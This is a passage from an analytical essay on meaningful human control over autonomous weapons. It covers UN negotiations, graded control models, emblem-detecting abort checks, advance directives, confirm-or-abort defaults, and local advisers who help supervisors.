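The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, described the remaining elements in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. They require human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law, and specify how people exercise both. They also require that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". The day before the report's adoption, he had told delegates that he chose this wording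 because actual understanding is difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also an automatic transcript. Under this wording, a weapon might pass because its engineers can understand it, even if the operator supervising it doesn't.

Negotiators removed stronger wording from the text in the last hours. Yu relays a *Washington Post* report in which anonymous sources said that American and Russian diplomats led the deletions, including a requirement for human review before an attack on a target selected by AI and a phrase about operating weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Neither government responded to the newspaper. Austria's delegate publicly confirmed part of this account, complaining in the United Nations transcript that paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes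 at the last minute. The chair's description is compatible with the sources' account, because a text can require human control in general without requiring a person to review a target before an attack.

States have argued about whether someone must always oversee the selection of a target and the strike, or whether earlier control can be enough. The chair put that question to them in May 2025, according to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In September 2026, Russia's position was that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of control for themselves. Under that position, a state could choose not to require live supervision if it considered its other controls sufficient.

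The group's 2023 report suggested limits on types of target, duration and scope, and training for operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Later drafts included an explicit restriction to military objectives by nature, but it had been removed by July 2026, and the ICRC asked for its return. The ICRC still considered the July draft a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch reached the same conclusion about the adopted text in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), although it thought the text did not reflect all the progress that states had made.

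According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the convention's parties decided in November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the decision as a step towards an agreement, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) emphasised American and Russian opposition to a treaty mandate. Both descriptions are fair, because states now have a process for writing rules, but any one of them can block the result, and the rules may not be binding. The instrument has no agreed content yet, so the decision does not settle what a supervisor must be able to do.

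### No requirement to know the local language

The American directive covers what operators know about the weapon but does not require them to know the local language or culture. The chair's summary of the September elements mentions neither, and the November decision leaves the content open. The ICRC comes closest by insisting on "context-specific human judgement" and warning that a gesture of surrender may make sense only in context, but its proposed treaty rules do not require supervisors to have the knowledge that such judgment needs.

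The existing duty to verify targets may partly fill this gap. A commander who never asks the interpreter in the next room what the word on the roof means would struggle to show that he did everything feasible to verify the target.

### Matching control to the weapon and the setting

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed a graded model of human control. They argue that in every case a person must be able to catch the weapon's mistakes, bear legal responsibility for the attack and make the moral decision, but that the amount of control needed for this varies with the weapon and the setting. A ship's missile defences, for example, call for a different amount of control than a drone over a crowded street.

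The roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale shows what the grades could look like:

| Level | What the person does | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Studies a target and starts the attack | Direct human choice |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that software suggests | Direct human choice |
| 3 | Approves a target that software has selected | Approval |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the strike | Supervision |
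| 5 | Takes no part after activation | None |

Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply the strictest control by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. Less control would be lawful only for exceptions listed in an international agreement. For example, a treaty could accept a human veto as enough control over guns that shoot down missiles at sea. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which is sensible when mistakes are hard to detect. The proposal also depends on states agreeing on the list, and in November they could not agree to use the word "negotiate".

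The levels describe a procedure but do not guarantee that anyone uses it well. If the source who described the Lavender system is right, officers who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male were operating at level 3. A graded rule would protect civilians better if it also specified what the person must see and how long they must have to look.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, groups controls by what an army can adjust. An army can limit the weapon itself, through its targets, running time and ability to shut down. It can control the environment by choosing an empty area or keeping civilians out with warnings and barriers. It can also set up the interaction between human and machine so that somebody can supervise and intervene.

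A simplified formula shows how these controls combine:

expected wrongful strikes = N × m × (1 − s)

Here N is the number of civilian vehicles that the weapon encounters, m is the chance that it tries to strike each one, and s is the chance that the supervisor stops it. If N is 20, m is 0.1 and s is 0.25, all invented values, the army should expect 1.5 wrongful strikes. Doubling the supervisor's success rate to 0.5 would reduce this to 1. Halving the number of civilian vehicles in the area would reduce it to 0.75 without any improvement in supervision. If jamming cuts the link, s falls to zero and the expected number rises to 2. A commander who expects jamming therefore has to arrange for an emptier area or a narrower target profile before launch.

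### Weapons that hold fire when they detect a protected sign

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed "MinAI", short for minimally just AI. The software would only have to recognise certain things that a weapon must not attack, such as a red cross or a person surrendering, which they consider much easier than deciding whom it may attack. In the simplest form, a person chooses the target and the software can only cancel the strike. The weapon keeps checking the scene as it approaches, and turns away or disarms itself if it detects something it must not attack.

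MinAI would mainly address the lack of time, and it would work without a radio link. With the wide-angle camera and the drone flying at 40 metres per second from the earlier examples, software that needs a one-metre emblem to fill 20 pixels can recognise it from about 83 metres, or 2.1 seconds before impact. The drone needs one second to swerve, which leaves just over one second for the decision. In that time, a detector that takes 41 milliseconds per frame could check the emblem about 26 times, while a supervisor who needs four seconds would be too late.

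The evidence that a weapon could detect a protective emblem and turn away comes only from tests of the system's parts. Nobody has published trials showing how often a weapon in flight would do both. The strikes examined earlier also suggest that the benefit would be limited. The markings at Kunduz and in Gaza may not have shown up on the attackers' sensors, and the attackers at Mariupol were probably unwilling to heed the markings there. Emblem detection also wouldn't help most civilians, because they carry no protective marking.

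The main objection to a check that stops drones from attacking anything marked with a red cross is that enemies will abuse it. Fighters who learn of the check have a reason to paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Governments have misused the emblem too. In 2008 Colombia's president, Álvaro Uribe, admitted that a soldier had worn the ICRC's emblem during a hostage rescue. The immediate harm to the attacker is a lost or delayed strike, which a person could reconsider after a closer look. The greater danger is that after a few such tricks the army will disable the check on every weapon, leaving real ambulances worse off. Commanders could reduce that risk by letting a human override the check for one target at a time and record the reason.

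A signal could be harder to fake than a painted emblem. The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem to mark the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations, and some designs use cryptographic signatures to show that a recognised authority issued it. An ambulance could broadcast a similar signal to nearby weapons. But fighters could steal the transmitter or ride in the ambulance, and jamming could block the signal.

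Commanders with a reliable check might also be tempted to release weapons closer to hospitals than they otherwise would. The ICRC's view that a technical feature does not by itself satisfy the duty of precaution applies to this check too.

### Orders written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons, in which people authorise certain actions before an operation that will be too fast, or too long and slow, for anyone to follow attentively. Devitt borrows the idea from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive telling doctors what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves.

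A commander might allow a drone to strike at most two armoured vehicles in one valley between 2 and 3 a.m., and order it to break off if it detects more than five people on foot. Lawyers and intelligence officers could review the order, and engineers would then turn it into conditions that the software checks before each strike. A log would record which condition allowed or stopped the attack.

This would give people more time to think, because they would make the judgment at a calmer moment. It would also settle who has authority, because a junior operator who sees one of the listed conditions already has orders to stop. The judgment may also be better informed if the commander consults someone who knows that shepherds cross the valley before dawn.

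Devitt argues by analogy with medical directives, and the medical evidence is not encouraging. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001) ran a randomised trial with 401 older patients, each paired with a relative or friend who might one day have to decide for them. Reading or discussing the patient's directive did not help the relative or friend predict which treatments the patient would want. A weapon has a different problem, because it will follow an instruction exactly, without having to guess what the commander meant, even in a situation that nobody foresaw. For example, the limit of five people on foot would not protect a family of seven inside a van.

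This is also why the ICRC holds that advance instructions are never enough on their own. Written limits still help when the link fails, and they record who made the decision. When the link works, they could free the supervisor to look for things the order left out.

### Breaking off unless someone confirms

Under ordinary supervision, the strike goes ahead if the supervisor is distracted or undecided. Designers can reverse this by having the weapon break off unless the supervisor confirms the target within a set time, which in effect turns supervision into approval with a deadline. This solves the problem of too little time, and it also helps when a supervisor has doubts but is reluctant to intervene.

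Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor reaches a judgment in time in half of all cases. Suppose also that when she does, she stops 70 per cent of wrongful strikes and mistakenly stops 5 per cent of lawful ones.

| | Strikes unless stopped | Breaks off unless confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strikes prevented | 35% | 85% |
| Lawful strikes carried out | 97.5% | 47.5% |

The design provides most of its extra protection by stopping strikes that nobody had time to judge, and most of the lawful strikes it prevents are also in this group. The main objection to the design is that an army under heavy jamming would lose even more lawful strikes. It makes most sense where civilians are likely to be present and a missed target can be attacked later.

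Research on other decisions suggests that defaults have a strong effect. In an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), 42 per cent of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82 per cent when they were donors unless they opted out. Officers with orders to destroy a target are probably less passive than people filling in a web form, so the effect may be smaller for weapons.

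Railways have long used a similar safeguard. Many trains brake automatically unless the driver keeps pressing a pedal or answers an alert. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack at the controls. The weight of his legs apparently held the pedal in position, and the train sped up and derailed, killing him and six passengers. A supervisor who presses "confirm" out of habit would similarly defeat a weapon's default. A designer could make her identify what she sees before the button works, or insert occasional test images of civilians to check that she is looking, but both would take some of her time.

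### People who know the place

If supervisors don't understand the local language or know the area, an army's most direct remedy is to give them advisers who do. Before the weapon is activated, these advisers could translate the signs on a map, explain what local people wear and carry, and say when children walk to school. During an operation, one adviser could sit with several supervisors and answer questions about what appears on their screens.

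Experience in Afghanistan gives this some support. Operations with Afghan forces tended to harm fewer civilians. The Afghan police standing with the American snipers recognised the farmer, but only after the shot. Neither fact shows how much an interpreter would help someone supervise an autonomous weapon, and nobody has published an experiment comparing supervisors who have an interpreter with those who don't.

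From 2007 to 2014, the US Army's Human Terrain System attached social scientists and other specialists to combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan. In a study for the National Defense University, Christopher Lamb and colleagues (2013) found that most of the commanders they interviewed valued their teams, but that the teams' quality varied widely. The commanders' satisfaction is weak evidence that the teams reduced civilian deaths. The American Anthropological Association opposed the programme in 2007, partly because the army could use the researchers' findings to select targets, which would endanger the people they had interviewed.

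An expert on a weapons team would be even closer to those decisions. The expert can save a school by recognising it, but might also wrongly assure a supervisor that a building is not a school. An interpreter from the capital may not know a valley's dialect or customs, and a local recruit may have a feud with the family in the next village. Armies could have a second person check important judgments when there is time, but qualified people are scarce.

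The day before a strike, an interpreter can tell the commander that the road will be full of trucks because of market day. This helps far more than the little she can do in the six seconds before a drone hits a minibus.
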